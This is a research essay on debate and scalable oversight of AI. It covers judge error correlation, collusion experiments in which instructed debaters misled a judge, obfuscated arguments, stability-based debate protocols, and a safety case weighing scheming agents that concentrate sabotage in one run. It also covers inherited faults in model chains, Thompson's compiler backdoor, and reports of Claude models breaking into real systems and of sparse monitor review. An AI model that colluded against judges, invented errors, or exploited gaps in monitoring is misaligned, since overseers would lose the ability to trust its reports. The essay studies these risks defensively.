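*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* offers a way to predict how little copies add. It treats the chance that a judge gets a question right, *q*, as varying from question to question, and uses the correlation *ρ* between the judges' errors to set how much it varies. For three judges who decide by majority, the jury's expected accuracy is the average of

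3*q*² − 2*q*³.

If each judge is right 80% of the time, a jury of three independent judges is right 89.6% of the time. With a correlation of 0.7 between judges, roughly what the MiniMax juries had, that falls to 80.5%. With a correlation of 0.95, as among the Qwen juries, it falls to 80.0%, no better than a single judge. Predictions that accounted for correlation were typically within one percentage point of the real results, while those that assumed independence were off by eight or nine points.

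The eight votes in Kenton and colleagues' experiment also come from a single model, so combining them makes the reward smoother but doesn't make the verdict much more accurate.

Different models on a jury can also make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examines 83 cases in which a cheaper judging model was confidently wrong. In 82 of them, the middle verdict of three stronger language models was the same wrong answer. No jury in the study was significantly better than its most accurate member. Wrong labels may again explain some of this, but a debater who found a trick that worked on one of these models would have a good chance of fooling the others.

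### Errors that people make too

Putting people back in charge replaces the AI judge's errors with human ones. Liu and colleagues tried four kinds of manipulation on people, all selected for swaying AI judges. Each moved verdicts in the expected direction, by 7 to 11 percentage points, but none had a statistically significant effect on its own. The results suggest that human and AI judges share some weaknesses, though the study didn't compare these manipulations with ones that left the AI judges unmoved. If the weaknesses overlap, people who audit an AI judge may miss some of the same tricks.

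Irving proposed a rule for coping with systematic human errors in UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), a post from the UK's AI Security Institute. Suppose people answer the small questions at the end of a debate, and are wrong on at most a fraction *ε* of all such questions, though nobody knows which. Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute her. Bob may choose a set of questions on which he can replace the human answer with any answer he likes. The set can be no larger than the assumed error rate:

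Pr(Bob overrules the answer to *x*) ≤ *ε*,

where *x* is a question drawn from some agreed distribution. If both debaters play perfectly, Alice wins only when her argument would survive that many errors, wherever they fall. She can't win by steering the debate to the one question that people get wrong, because Bob can overrule it.

Bob's choices are too numerous to list. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob before the debate and asking it, separately for each question, whether to overrule the answer. The judge can test the copy on random questions to check that it doesn't overrule too many answers.

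The difficulty is choosing which distribution of questions the error rate should cover. If people err on 1% of ordinary questions, they may still err more often in debates, because trained debaters don't ask ordinary questions. The debaters may have learned to end every debate on a question that people get wrong. Developers can observe which questions the debaters ask, but would still have to assume an error rate for those questions.

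A reader of the post had the opposite concern, that the rule might make it too hard to win. If questions about passports make up less than 1% of the distribution, Bob can overrule all of them, so Alice loses any debate about passports even when she is right. Another question in the comments was how anyone could measure *ε* on questions without known answers. One reply was to have larger teams of experts spend more time on a sample. Another was to raise *ε* until the system stops being useful and then lower it slightly, though this sets the level of protection by what keeps the system useful instead of by how often people are wrong.

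The rule could apply to an AI judge in the same way. It also gives Bob considerable power, on the assumption that he wants to defeat Alice.

### Debaters that share an aim

None of these experiments tests debaters that share an aim of their own. The closest are the runs in which Kenton and colleagues told Alice to give wrong answers. In some runs with the weakened judge, they also told Bob to lead the judge to the wrong verdict by defending Alice when she was wrong and attacking her when she was right.

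Together, these instructions amount to collusion against the judge, and at first the debaters followed them. Alice made unexplained leaps to wrong answers, and once revealed this by writing, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Bob overlooked obvious errors or accepted faulty mathematics. Training then ended the collusion. Alice went back to solving problems properly, and her peak accuracy was about the same as in the ordinary runs.

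Bob's behavior improved only in part. He continued to invent errors in correct solutions, and the judge continued to believe him. His instructions encouraged this, and so did his reward, which was higher whenever the judge rejected Alice, so training gave him no incentive to stop.

The researchers call this a relatively mild test. Instructions are a weak motive, and a model can stop following them as soon as it discovers that other behavior earns more reward. A model with an aim of its own might use the exploration hacking described earlier to avoid discovering this.

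Making the debaters cooperate openly doesn't remove the danger. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked two models to find the crux of their disagreement and allowed either to change its mind. Weak judges were right 62.1% of the time after this exchange, compared with 49.2% after a debate in which neither side could concede. But the researchers assume that the models generally follow instructions, and they say that dishonest models are a similar threat to this method and to debate. They also focused on questions where the models initially disagreed and at least one was right, which leaves out errors that both models share from the start. Their analysis shows that when the two models usually end up agreeing, the result depends mainly on the models and only weakly on the judge's ability.

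In a stronger test, researchers would first train debaters to protect a particular falsehood, much as Jang and colleagues trained models to underperform. The researchers could then reward the debaters for winning and see whether either one exposes the falsehood. They would need to know the truth themselves, because an AI judge that accepted the falsehood would report nothing unusual.

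## Which assumptions behind debate have to be checked from outside it?

Researchers could find the faults in these experiments because they already knew the right answers. On questions that nobody can check, a developer would have to rely on theory. Several theorems show that certain forms of debate lead to correct verdicts, but each has conditions, and the developer needs some reason to believe that they hold. A debate can supply part of that reason, but to supply the rest it would have to assume that the conditions hold.

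### What perfect debaters could settle

The oldest theorem comes from the 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues. It replaces the human judge with a computer program, *H*, which reads a question *q* and the debaters' statements and answers yes or no. The program runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The debaters have unlimited computing power.

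Working alone, *H* can answer only questions that it can solve itself. If Alice may offer a solution *x*, it can also answer questions whose solutions are easy to check. If Bob may then reply with *y*, Alice wins only if some statement of hers survives every possible reply:

∃*x* ∀*y*: *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1.

Each further exchange adds another "there is" (∃) or "for every" (∀), so debate can settle harder questions. If longer questions may have more exchanges, perfect play lets *H* decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the question's length, however long it takes.

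Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are really 25. She also has to say how many there are up to 50. If she truthfully says 15, she has committed herself to 11 in the upper half, where there are only 10. Bob points to that half, Alice has to split it again, and the dispute narrows:

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
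|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 26 | 25 |
| 51–100 | 11 | 10 |
| 76–100 | 5 | 4 |
| 89–100 | 3 | 2 |
| 89–94 | 2 | 1 |
| 89–91 | 2 | 1 |
| 91 | 1 | 0 |

The judge only has to add, subtract and notice that 91 is 7 × 13. Doubling the range adds one row, so about 100 rounds would settle a dispute over the first 10³⁰ numbers. But Bob has to know at every step which half contains the lie, so he has to know the true counts. The theorem assumes that he does. Irving and colleagues don't expect practical machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE.

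Debate also requires that any part of a document or image the debaters show the judge be genuine. This matters for faults in the debate itself. Two debaters can't usefully argue over whether a coin landed heads if nobody shows the judge the coin. Likewise, they can't usefully argue over whether someone has altered the scoring program unless the judge can see the real file.

### Why the human judge has to be a black box

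Computer scientists have known since 1992 that a single powerful system can convince a polynomial-time judge of the answer to any PSPACE problem, as long as the judge can ask random questions. A second debater may therefore seem unnecessary.

The single-system proof requires access to the judge's reasoning. It rewrites the judge's formula as a polynomial, replacing "*x* and *y*" with *x* × *y* and "not *x*" with 1 − *x*. The judge then tests the polynomial at random numbers, such as *x* = 17, which is very likely to expose a false claim. People can't reason with such values. They can say whether the passport office offers expedited service, but not what would follow if that statement had a truth value of 17.

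For this reason, theorists model human judgement as an oracle, which answers questions without revealing how. A result about debate has to remain true when everyone involved can consult the oracle. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the single-system theorem is false under this condition. The theorem for two competing debaters still holds, because its proof only requires the judge to answer the final question.

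So the case for a second debater, and the worry about collusion that comes with it, arises partly because nobody can write human judgment as a formula. The oracle also limits what the theorems show, because in them the correct answer is whatever follows from the oracle's answers. If people consistently misjudge some kind of question, a debate can satisfy every condition of the theorem and still reach a false conclusion.

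### Flaws that neither debater can find

Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tested debate with people as both debaters and judges, mostly on physics questions. They found and repaired several faults in the rules. For example, rewarding debaters only for winning encouraged overconfidence. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true, a debater who puts it at 99.99% looks better than an honest opponent 98% of the time. They replaced this reward with a score that heavily penalises confident mistakes.

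They had no fix for what they call obfuscated arguments. In such an argument, both debaters know the conclusion is false, so they know the argument contains a flaw, but neither can find it.

Their simplest example is about RSA-2048, a 617-digit number used as a challenge in cryptography. Fast tests show that it isn't prime, but finding its factors is extremely hard. A dishonest debater argues that it has no prime factor below some number *X* and none above *X*, and therefore none at all. One of the two claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without knowing something about the factors. She can only insist that there is a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about her proof.

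Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool anyone, since the two arguments look so different. They worried more about the physics debates, because they could build obfuscated arguments that they couldn't distinguish from honest ones for every question they had been studying. To build such an argument, a debater asserts a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong, then repeats the process. After ten such claims for a wrong answer, the chance that all are true is roughly one in a thousand if they are independent, but the debater doesn't know which are false.

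Checking a few steps doesn't help much. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false, a judge who checks 100 at random will miss it 90% of the time. In those cases, every step the judge checks is sound, just as in an honest argument.

Unlike the failures described so far, obfuscation can occur when neither debater is hiding anything, both are trying to win, and the honest one can detect that the answer is wrong. A debater from another developer may do no better, because some flaws are hard for any system to locate.

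An honest debater may also have only a long argument to offer. An expert may be justifiably 90% confident in an answer from experience with similar cases, yet be unable to justify it in steps that a layperson can check. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate could verify only two kinds of argument. The first is short enough, given the computing power used in training, for the debaters to find any flaw. The second is robust enough to be wrong only if it contains many flaws, so that a random search would find one.

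### Writing everything out

The 2023 paper avoids obfuscation by requiring debaters to be able to carry out the whole argument. Both receive the same instructions for solving a problem in, say, a million steps, some of which call for human judgement. Alice announces the result and the state of the work halfway through. Bob has followed the same instructions, so he knows whether her halfway state is right and can point to the half containing the mistake. After about 20 rounds of halving, only one step is in dispute, and a person judges it.

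Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras call this debate doubly efficient because it limits the work of both the judge and the honest debater. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the task is. An honest debater needs only a little more computation than solving the problem takes, and has the advantage even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

In one example, a model drafts a legal contract in which a misplaced comma could cost millions. People would judge only a small, fixed number of sentences, but the model would have to be able to justify every passage in a form that experts could check. This requirement excludes answers the model reaches only by something like intuition. The method also relies on Bob after training, when developers would treat his silence as approval of whatever Alice wrote, without consulting anyone.

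### Making the debater find the mistake

In classic debate, an objector who can't locate the flaw loses. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, reverse this burden:

1. Alice, the prover, breaks her answer into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each claim is true.
3. Alice picks a claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
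4. They repeat the process with that claim until the judge can decide it.

In the RSA example, Bob could give each of the two claims a 50% chance. To beat him, Alice would have to say which number is too low. She can't do that reliably without knowing something about the factors, so Bob wins if neither debater can find the flaw.

But if Bob can win by expressing doubt, he might also defeat honest arguments. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, all of which must hold, and their errors are independent. If each step has a 99.9% chance of being true, the conclusion has a 90% chance. If Bob puts each step at 99%, the conclusion drops to 37%. He has changed each number by less than one percentage point, so Alice can hardly show that any single estimate is unreasonable.

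The protocol therefore guarantees a win for an honest Alice only if she can find a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in the probabilities of its parts. If she has only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects her answer even when it is right. This makes the protocol less useful but doesn't cause it to accept a false answer.

The guarantee against a dishonest Alice is weaker than it sounds. It applies on average over a set of questions, and to a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then chooses his best response. By the theorem, for any Alice there is a Bob with comparable computing power who can beat her, but training has to find that Bob while Alice keeps changing. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open research problems, noted that the proof that such a Bob exists relied on an exponential-time algorithm,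 and that this was probably unavoidable.

A 2026 revision by Brown-Cohen and colleagues reports that the theorem was also wrong at first, because of how it defined stability. The original definition used the probability of each claim given the others, when it should have used the probability of each claim on its own. Chen, Li and Xun, three of the revision's six authors, found and corrected the error.

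### Ruling out fragile arguments

The same three researchers and Brown-Cohen went on to propose a simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Alice breaks her claim into smaller ones and says which of them are true. Everyone agrees beforehand on a rule for combining them, such as accepting the original claim if most of the smaller ones are true. Bob then either shows that the result is too sensitive to a few errors, in which case Alice loses, or picks one of her smaller claims for the next round.

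Their example is a statistical assumption that people would accept if most published papers in a field supported it. Bob doesn't have to know which papers Alice has misrepresented. He can pick at random from those she has counted in her favour, and his chance of success depends on how many lies she needs:

| Alice's claim | Fewest lies if her conclusion is false | Chance that a random pick finds one |
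|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers support it | 17 of 66 | 26% |
| 50 of 99 papers support it | 1 of 50 | 2% |
| All 99 steps of an argument hold | 1 of 99 | 1% |

The protocol permits arguments like the first and lets Bob reject ones like the other two. Li, Xun and colleagues measure the difference by a number *ρ*, called fractional block sensitivity. With the best way of sampling, Bob has at least a 1/*ρ* chance of choosing a lie, so *ρ* is about 4 for the first argument. Over *d* levels of debate, he reaches a lie that the judge can see with probability at least

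1/*ρ*<sup>*d*</sup>.

With three levels and a *ρ* of 4, a single debate would have a 1 in 64 chance of catching a dishonest Alice. Repeating the debate 300 times would raise that chance to about 99%, while reading every claim at the lowest level would mean checking almost a million.

This guarantee holds for every question, not just on average. Honesty is also a dominant strategy, meaning that each debater does best by being honest whatever the other does, so neither has to predict its opponent. Li, Xun and colleagues expect this to make training much more stable.

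They also prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can find the flaw with substantially fewer questions, so researchers can improve on this only by using some knowledge of how people judge. Barnes and Christiano had suspected something similar six years earlier, when they wrote that an argument too long to check would have to survive a random search.

Bob's part is now so simple that an ordinary program could probably play it, by working out the sampling probabilities and drawing a claim. Such a program would share none of Alice's goals and have no reason to collude with her. But it might need many more debates than a skilled critic who could go straight to the flaw. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) drops the second debater and extends proofs by a single system to computations that consult an oracle. According to Li, Xun and colleagues, such proofs exist if the computation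 tolerates errors in a small share of the oracle's answers, or if those answers follow a special algebraic pattern. Human judgements seem unlikely to follow such a pattern, so the first condition, which is close to stability, is more promising.

Whatever Bob's motives, if the 66 papers all rely on one faulty dataset, they amount to a single piece of evidence, and a judge who doesn't know about the fault will approve every paper he picks. UK AISI warns that an AI system could create false confidence by offering evidence that only appears to be independent, and asks whether oversight methods such as debate could themselves determine whether evidence is independent. Sometimes they could, since Bob can show the judge that two papers use the same data. But if Bob finds no connection, the judge can't tell whether none exists or Bob missed it.

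### From the theorems to a safety case

The safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues brings these conditions together. The argument for their offline research agent rests on four key claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. At such an equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases, *ε*′.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, *ε*.
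4. The agent can't cause an unacceptable outcome at that error rate.

For the first claim, a developer could observe that further training brings little improvement. But the debaters may be stuck at a local equilibrium, where no small change would help either of them, though a very different strategy would. Buhl and colleagues think the most likely reason would be exploration hacking, which nobody can yet rule out, but they describe this as mostly a hunch and leave the space for evidence blank. They cite a result that equilibria are quick to compute in games small enough to write out as a table, but a debate between language models is far too large for that.

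The second claim can't be supported by checking the agent's answers, so Buhl and colleagues compare the debate with an imaginary process, *M*, that explores every possible argument and counterargument and consults a judge at the end of each line of argument. A developer would have to show that the debate gives almost the same results as *M*, and that *M*'s results are true. The theorems address the first part, but the second depends on whether step-by-step argument leads to the truth. A good researcher's sense of which experiment to run may be correct but impossible to defend step by step. A false claim might also succeed in prover-estimator debate if a word changes its meaning between branches of the argument, because the protocol has no cross-examination.

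The truth of *M* also depends on whether its judges make systematic errors. People may judge wrongly, and the model that stands in for them may not judge as they would. Developers could estimate human error by running trial debates on questions whose answers they already know, but people who judge mathematics well may judge other subjects badly.

The stand-in judge might collude with the system in training. Buhl and colleagues suggest testing whether the judge is capable of the planning and deception that collusion requires, but they aren't sure that a highly capable judge would turn out to lack these abilities. If it has them, they hope that the methods used to prevent scheming elsewhere in the safety case would also work on the judge.

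That hope risks being circular. Elsewhere in the safety case, the debate rewards keep the agent honest, and the simulated judge decides those rewards. If it also decides the debates used to train or test itself, a dishonest judge can approve its own conduct. People therefore have to judge some of the same debates, without the model having any information about which ones. Even these checks may miss rare deceptions. If the model misreports one verdict in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 verdicts has a 37% chance of containing no false ones, and reducing that chance to 5% takes a sample of about 3,000.

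The fourth claim calls for a different kind of evidence. Buhl and colleagues conservatively treat every error as the most harmful action available to the agent, then ask how many such actions, *Z*, it would need to sabotage the research. If the agent takes 10,000 actions in a run with an error rate of 0.1%, it will make 10 errors on average. If *Z* is 30 and the errors are independent, the chance that it makes enough errors to sabotage the research is about one in four million.

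But a scheming agent's errors may not be independent. Over 100 runs, the same average error rate would allow 1,000 bad actions, and the agent could save them all for one run. The calculation protects the developer only if the limit holds within each run. Retraining afterwards would come too late to stop the sabotage. Buhl and colleagues also note that the agent may become more capable as training continues, which could lower *Z*. They conclude that the overall argument is not strong with current techniques.

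### What a debate could establish about itself

A debate can test some of these assumptions without relying on them, usually when a debater can point to something that the judge or an engineer can check directly.

| Assumption | Evidence that would support it | Could a debate supply that evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum payoffs | Inspection of the scoring program and its records; experiments on whether the debaters want anything besides winning | In part. A debater can point to a faulty line of code, but has no reason to do so if the fault benefits both sides. |
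| Equilibrium reached | Little improvement from further training; evidence that the debaters are not withholding strong arguments | No. Debaters who withhold their best arguments can do the same when debating this question. |
| Bounded judge error | Trial debates with known answers, on questions like those that trained debaters ask | No, if the same judge decides. A debater can suggest where the judge may be wrong, but someone else has to confirm it. |
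| Faithful simulation of human judgement | Human verdicts on a secret random sample; tests of the model's ability to deceive | No, if the simulated judge decides. A debate before people could expose particular discrepancies. |
| Stability | A calculation of how far the conclusion depends on each part; trials showing how often real questions have stable arguments | Largely, for a single argument, if the rule for combining its parts is sound. It can't show how common such arguments are. |
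| Low-stakes deployment | Security tests; analysis of how much harm a limited number of actions could do | In part. A debater can propose a way to escape for engineers to test, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. |

Stability needs the least checking from outside the debate. Alice has to state which of her claims are true, so anyone can calculate how many errors would overturn her conclusion. But people still have to decide whether the rule she uses to get from those claims to her conclusion is right. If most papers in a field are poor, for example, agreement among a majority of them proves little, and the calculation won't show that.

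For most of the other assumptions, debate is better at finding counterexamples than at showing that there are none. One working escape route disproves the claim that a deployment is low-stakes, and engineers can test the route without trusting the system that found it. They have no such test when a debater finds no route. Its failure is evidence that none exists only to the extent that it was able and willing to look, which the assumption about equilibrium is supposed to establish.

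The judge's errors are harder still to check, because they affect the evidence for other assumptions. Developers recognise equilibrium partly by watching rewards level off, and the judge sets the rewards. In Kenton and colleagues' early runs, Bob's long critiques fooled the judge, so his rewards had little room left to rise even though the debate was failing. Letting Bob overrule a limited share of the judge's answers may not solve this. UK AISI's post on systematic human errors leaves open how well that rule would work when the debaters' computing power is limited.

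The proofs are easier to check from outside. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras formalised one of their main theorems in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step of a proof without relying on a debater or a judge. Such a check would have rejected a faulty proof about prover-estimator debate, but it can't show whether the corrected definition of stability fits the arguments that real debaters make.

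## What happens when an overseer depends on the system it oversees?

Debate is one of several methods in which people oversee an AI system with help from that system or a closely related one. The other methods have the same problem, as do companies that use their current models to build and test the next ones.

### Knowing what the system knows

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2018 debate proposal, called this difficulty the informed oversight problem. An overseer who rewards a system for good actions must be able to work out everything the system knows about how good each action is. Otherwise the system can earn rewards for actions it knows are bad.

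One of his early examples was plagiarism. Suppose a developer rewards a system for making original pictures, and the system copies an obscure painting. The system has the information to identify the painting it copied, but the overseer would have to compare the picture with every possible source.

An overseer can have this problem even if it is the more intelligent of the two. Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes a strong agent B that rewards a weaker agent A for each action *y*. B wants A to maximise the action's true value, *U*(*y*), but A maximises the reward, B(*y*). These goals match only if B(*y*) is an efficient estimate of *U*(*y*) relative to A, which roughly means that A can't predict B's mistakes. If B would give 6 points to an honest but mediocre picture and 9 to a skilful copy that is really worth nothing, A needs to know only about this one mistake to exploit it.

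An overseer needs to know what the system has concluded, as well as having access to the same data, but doesn't have to follow every calculation the system makes. For example, an AI system that defends a computer network may recognise an attack from a pattern in the traffic, while a person looking at the same traffic notices nothing.

Debate is meant to solve the problem of the judge's dependence on the system by adding a second source of information. If the second debater is a copy of the first, it has the same information and benefits from revealing it. Other proposals combine a person and the model to form the overseer.

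### Models that help oversee their successors

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes iterated amplification for tasks too complicated for a person to evaluate directly. The method builds a training signal for hard problems by combining solutions to easier ones, and needs no external reward.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines Amp(*M*) as the procedure in which a person answers a question with access to a model *M*. Training then teaches *M* to imitate Amp(*M*), and the process repeats with the improved model.

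For example, a person planning a month abroad might ask *M* about passports, flights and the weather, and combine the replies into a plan. The next version of *M* learns to produce the whole plan at once. A person planning a year abroad can then ask it for twelve monthly plans. Christiano and colleagues found that the method could efficiently learn complex behaviour in algorithmic tasks, which are much more clearly defined than planning a trip.

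*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes recursive reward modelling, which trains agents with feedback instead of imitation. People rate an agent's work, a reward model learns to predict their ratings, and the agent trains to earn high predicted ratings. Agents trained this way then help people rate work on harder tasks. For instance, people could consult an agent trained in traffic planning before rating another agent's design for a city. According to the survey *AI Alignment* (2023), the first agent learns from human feedback alone, and each later level relies on feedback from the level below.

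Neither method guarantees that the resulting model shares its overseers' goals. The 2020 overview therefore considers adding intermittent oversight to amplification, so that Amp(*M*) inspects *M* whenever the model that *M* is learning to imitate changes. The inspector can ask *M* for help, and so may be able to learn everything *M* knows. If the inspector is still unsure whether *M* is acceptable, they can retrain it to be easier to understand. But if *M* is concealing something, the inspector is relying on that same model for help.

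### Does trust carry over?

The hope behind these chains resembles a mathematical proof by induction:

1. The first system is trustworthy.
2. If a system is trustworthy, people who use it to check its successor will approve the successor only if that is trustworthy too.

If both premises are true, every system in the chain is trustworthy, however capable the later ones become.

The first premise looks safe if the first system is simple enough for people to examine thoroughly. But a developer who starts a chain today would start from a model that is already hard to examine. In July 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed that some of them had broken into real organisations' systems during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. In its alignment assessment of the incidents, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".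 It has since added tests aimed at this behaviour, including a misconfigured hacking exercise that the model can't solve without leaving the permitted area. Those tests should help with the fault Anthropic now knows about, but the first premise also covers faults nobody has discovered.

The second premise requires a checker to be competent as well as well-intentioned, and even small mistakes can grow along the chain. Suppose a person using amplification answers every question by asking the model five smaller ones, and one wrong reply makes the whole answer wrong. Suppose also that each new model imitates the resulting answers perfectly. If the first model is wrong on 1% of questions, the next three are wrong on about 5%, 22% and 72%.

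The person can stop this growth by catching wrong replies. If they catch a share *c* of them, each generation multiplies a small error rate by about

5(1 − *c*),

so errors shrink only if the person catches more than 80%. With 100 smaller questions they would have to catch more than 99%. The requirement is less severe when an answer can survive a few wrong replies, much as stable arguments can in debate. But it applies to each new generation, while the questions move further beyond what the person can check.

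Some faults are more serious than a wrong reply, such as a tendency to mislead overseers. For another illustration, suppose each of ten generations comes out of training with a serious fault, and that its predecessor's check lets the fault through with probability 3%, independently of the other checks. The chance that at least one fault gets through is

1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 26%.

If later checks are equally good at finding inherited faults, most faults don't last. One that slipped into the fourth generation would also have to get past the check on the fifth, so the chance that the tenth system is faulty is only 3%. But if a system can't recognise a fault it has itself, the fault stays in the chain, and the chance that the tenth system is faulty is the full 26%.

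Inherited bias can weaken the checks even before a serious fault gets through. Each generation might pass on a bias too slight to get the next model rejected, but large enough to make it a slightly worse checker. Related models can pick up traits from each other even through training data that looks harmless. If the chance of missing a serious fault rises by one percentage point per generation, from 3% to 12%, the chance of at least one miss over those ten generations is 54%.

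*AI Alignment* treats inner alignment, the question of what a trained model actually pursues, as a separate challenge for recursive reward modelling. People need tools that reveal deceptive or disastrous tendencies in both the agent and the reward model. They must also verify that the reward model isn't itself optimising for anything and that the agent remains myopic. If they rely on the previous agent to interpret the tools' results, they are again assuming that the previous agent is trustworthy.

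### The compiler that hid its own backdoor

Computer security has a well-known chain of this kind. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler translates it into the binary code that a machine runs. A compiler is itself a program, so programmers usually compile each new version with an older one.

Ken Thompson showed what can go wrong in his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust". An attacker changes a compiler's binary so that it adds a backdoor whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords. The attacker also makes it insert both of these tricks into the new binary whenever it compiles a compiler. The source code of both programs can then be clean, so people who read it will find nothing wrong, but recompiling it with the altered compiler will reproduce the backdoor.

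Thompson tried this on a real victim. According to *Countering "Trusting Trust"*, a post on Bruce Schneier's security blog, he could log in without a password and take full control of the machine. The victim didn't notice even after examining the binaries with a disassembler, which turns binary code back into readable code, because the compiler had rigged the disassembler too.

The attack had a reputation for being impossible to counter. Wheeler's *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005) described a practical way to detect it, and his doctoral dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), developed the method. Someone who suspects a compiler binary, *C*, needs its source code, *S*, and a second compiler, *T*, from somewhere else.

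1. Compile *S* with *C*, and check that the result is identical to *C*. This confirms that *C* reproduces itself.
2. Compile *S* with *T*, and call the result *C*₁. Its binary code will probably look different from *C*, because *T* translates in its own way, but *C*₁ should do what *S* describes.
3. Compile *S* again, this time with *C*₁, and call the result *C*₂.
4. Compare *C*₂ with *C*, bit by bit.

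If *C* corresponds to *S*, it follows the same rules as *C*₁, so the two should translate *S* into identical binaries. Step 1 confirmed that *C* translates *S* into a copy of *C*, and *C*₁ translates it into *C*₂, so *C* and *C*₂ should match. If *C* contains a backdoor that isn't in *S*, *C*₂ won't contain it, and the two will differ. The comparison requires compilers that always give the same output for the same input. A difference may also have another cause, such as an ordinary defect in one of the compilers. A match shows that *C* corresponds to *S*, but someone still has to read *S* for malicious instructions.

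*T* only has to translate *S* correctly, which requires it to be free of the fault the test is meant to detect. It can be slow, produce clumsy code and fail on most other programs.

A commenter on LWN, a Linux news site, objected that the method still requires a trusted or verified second compiler, so Thompson's point stands. That is correct, but people no longer have to trust that *C* is clean, only that *T* hasn't been subverted in a matching way, and they can repeat the test with other compilers. In a mailing-list discussion of the dissertation, Evron (2009) remarked that the same worry extends beyond the compiler until people accept something on blind faith. Wheeler replied that "compiler" could reasonably include other components. For instance, someone who distrusts the whole machine could run *T* on a different one.

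A weak checker can expose a strong system's fault if it doesn't share the fault, which is encouraging for AI oversight. But the comparison fails at step 4, because no source text determines what a model's weights should be. The closest equivalent is the training code and data. If a developer reran the training with an unrelated model doing the parts that the previous model helped with, the new weights would differ from the old ones whether or not anything was wrong. Even an exact match would only show that the weights came from that training process. Nobody can tell how a model will behave by reading its training data, the way a programmer can tell what the compiler will do by reading *S*. And if the previous model wrote some of that data, the data may already contain its faults.

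Wheeler's method still works on compilers, including those that build the software used in oversight. A developer can only loosely imitate it for judgements, by having an unrelated model grade the same transcripts and sending the disagreements to a person. Agreement between the models is much weaker evidence than two identical binaries, because models from different developers often make the same mistakes.

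### How far one developer relies on its own models

Anthropic publishes some of the most detailed figures on how much of its own research AI does. In *When AI builds itself*, the company wrote that if systems become capable of fully building their successors, the ways people secure, monitor and shape them will matter much more. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck inside the company.

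In September 2026 Anthropic introduced its R&D Automation Index, which rates research tasks on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that 26% of the company's AI research and development had reached AL4 by August, up from less than 1% in February. At that level Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At least 90% of the work had reached AL3, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction. Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

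Anthropic notes that it used its own models to make these ratings, so the index is an example of the reliance it measures. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work. A model might rate AI's contribution too high or too low, and a later model might rate the same work differently, so a trend in the index could partly reflect a change in the rater. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed a separate Anthropic document with access to private data. It found that the document understated how much development was speeding up, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

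The main safeguard Anthropic describes for its research agents is monitoring. An online monitor screens each action before the agent carries it out, and a second system reviews the agents' activity afterwards. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the blocking rate as one in 47,000, from more than a billion decisions that month, which works out to at least 21,000 blocked decisions.

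People see very little of this activity. The second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand, and passes about 50 of the most urgent to human reviewers. If these figures all describe the same stream of transcripts, a person reviews about one in every one or two million. The reviewers can judge whether those 50 alarms were justified, but to find out what the monitor missed, they would need a sample of unflagged transcripts or transcripts with deliberately planted faults.

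### Claude as an alignment researcher

In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* examined whether language models could help align themselves. In a larger study that August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner assigned agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models, including deception, flattery and reward hacking.

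For each kind, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read about earlier methods, proposed a new one, and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on a single processor. A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks, and the agents shared their findings and tried again. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

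(new score − original score)/(1 − original score).

Raising a model's score from 0.6 to 0.8, for example, achieves half of the possible improvement. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares, which falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve. An agent therefore couldn't succeed by improving a model on one test of deception and ignoring the rest.

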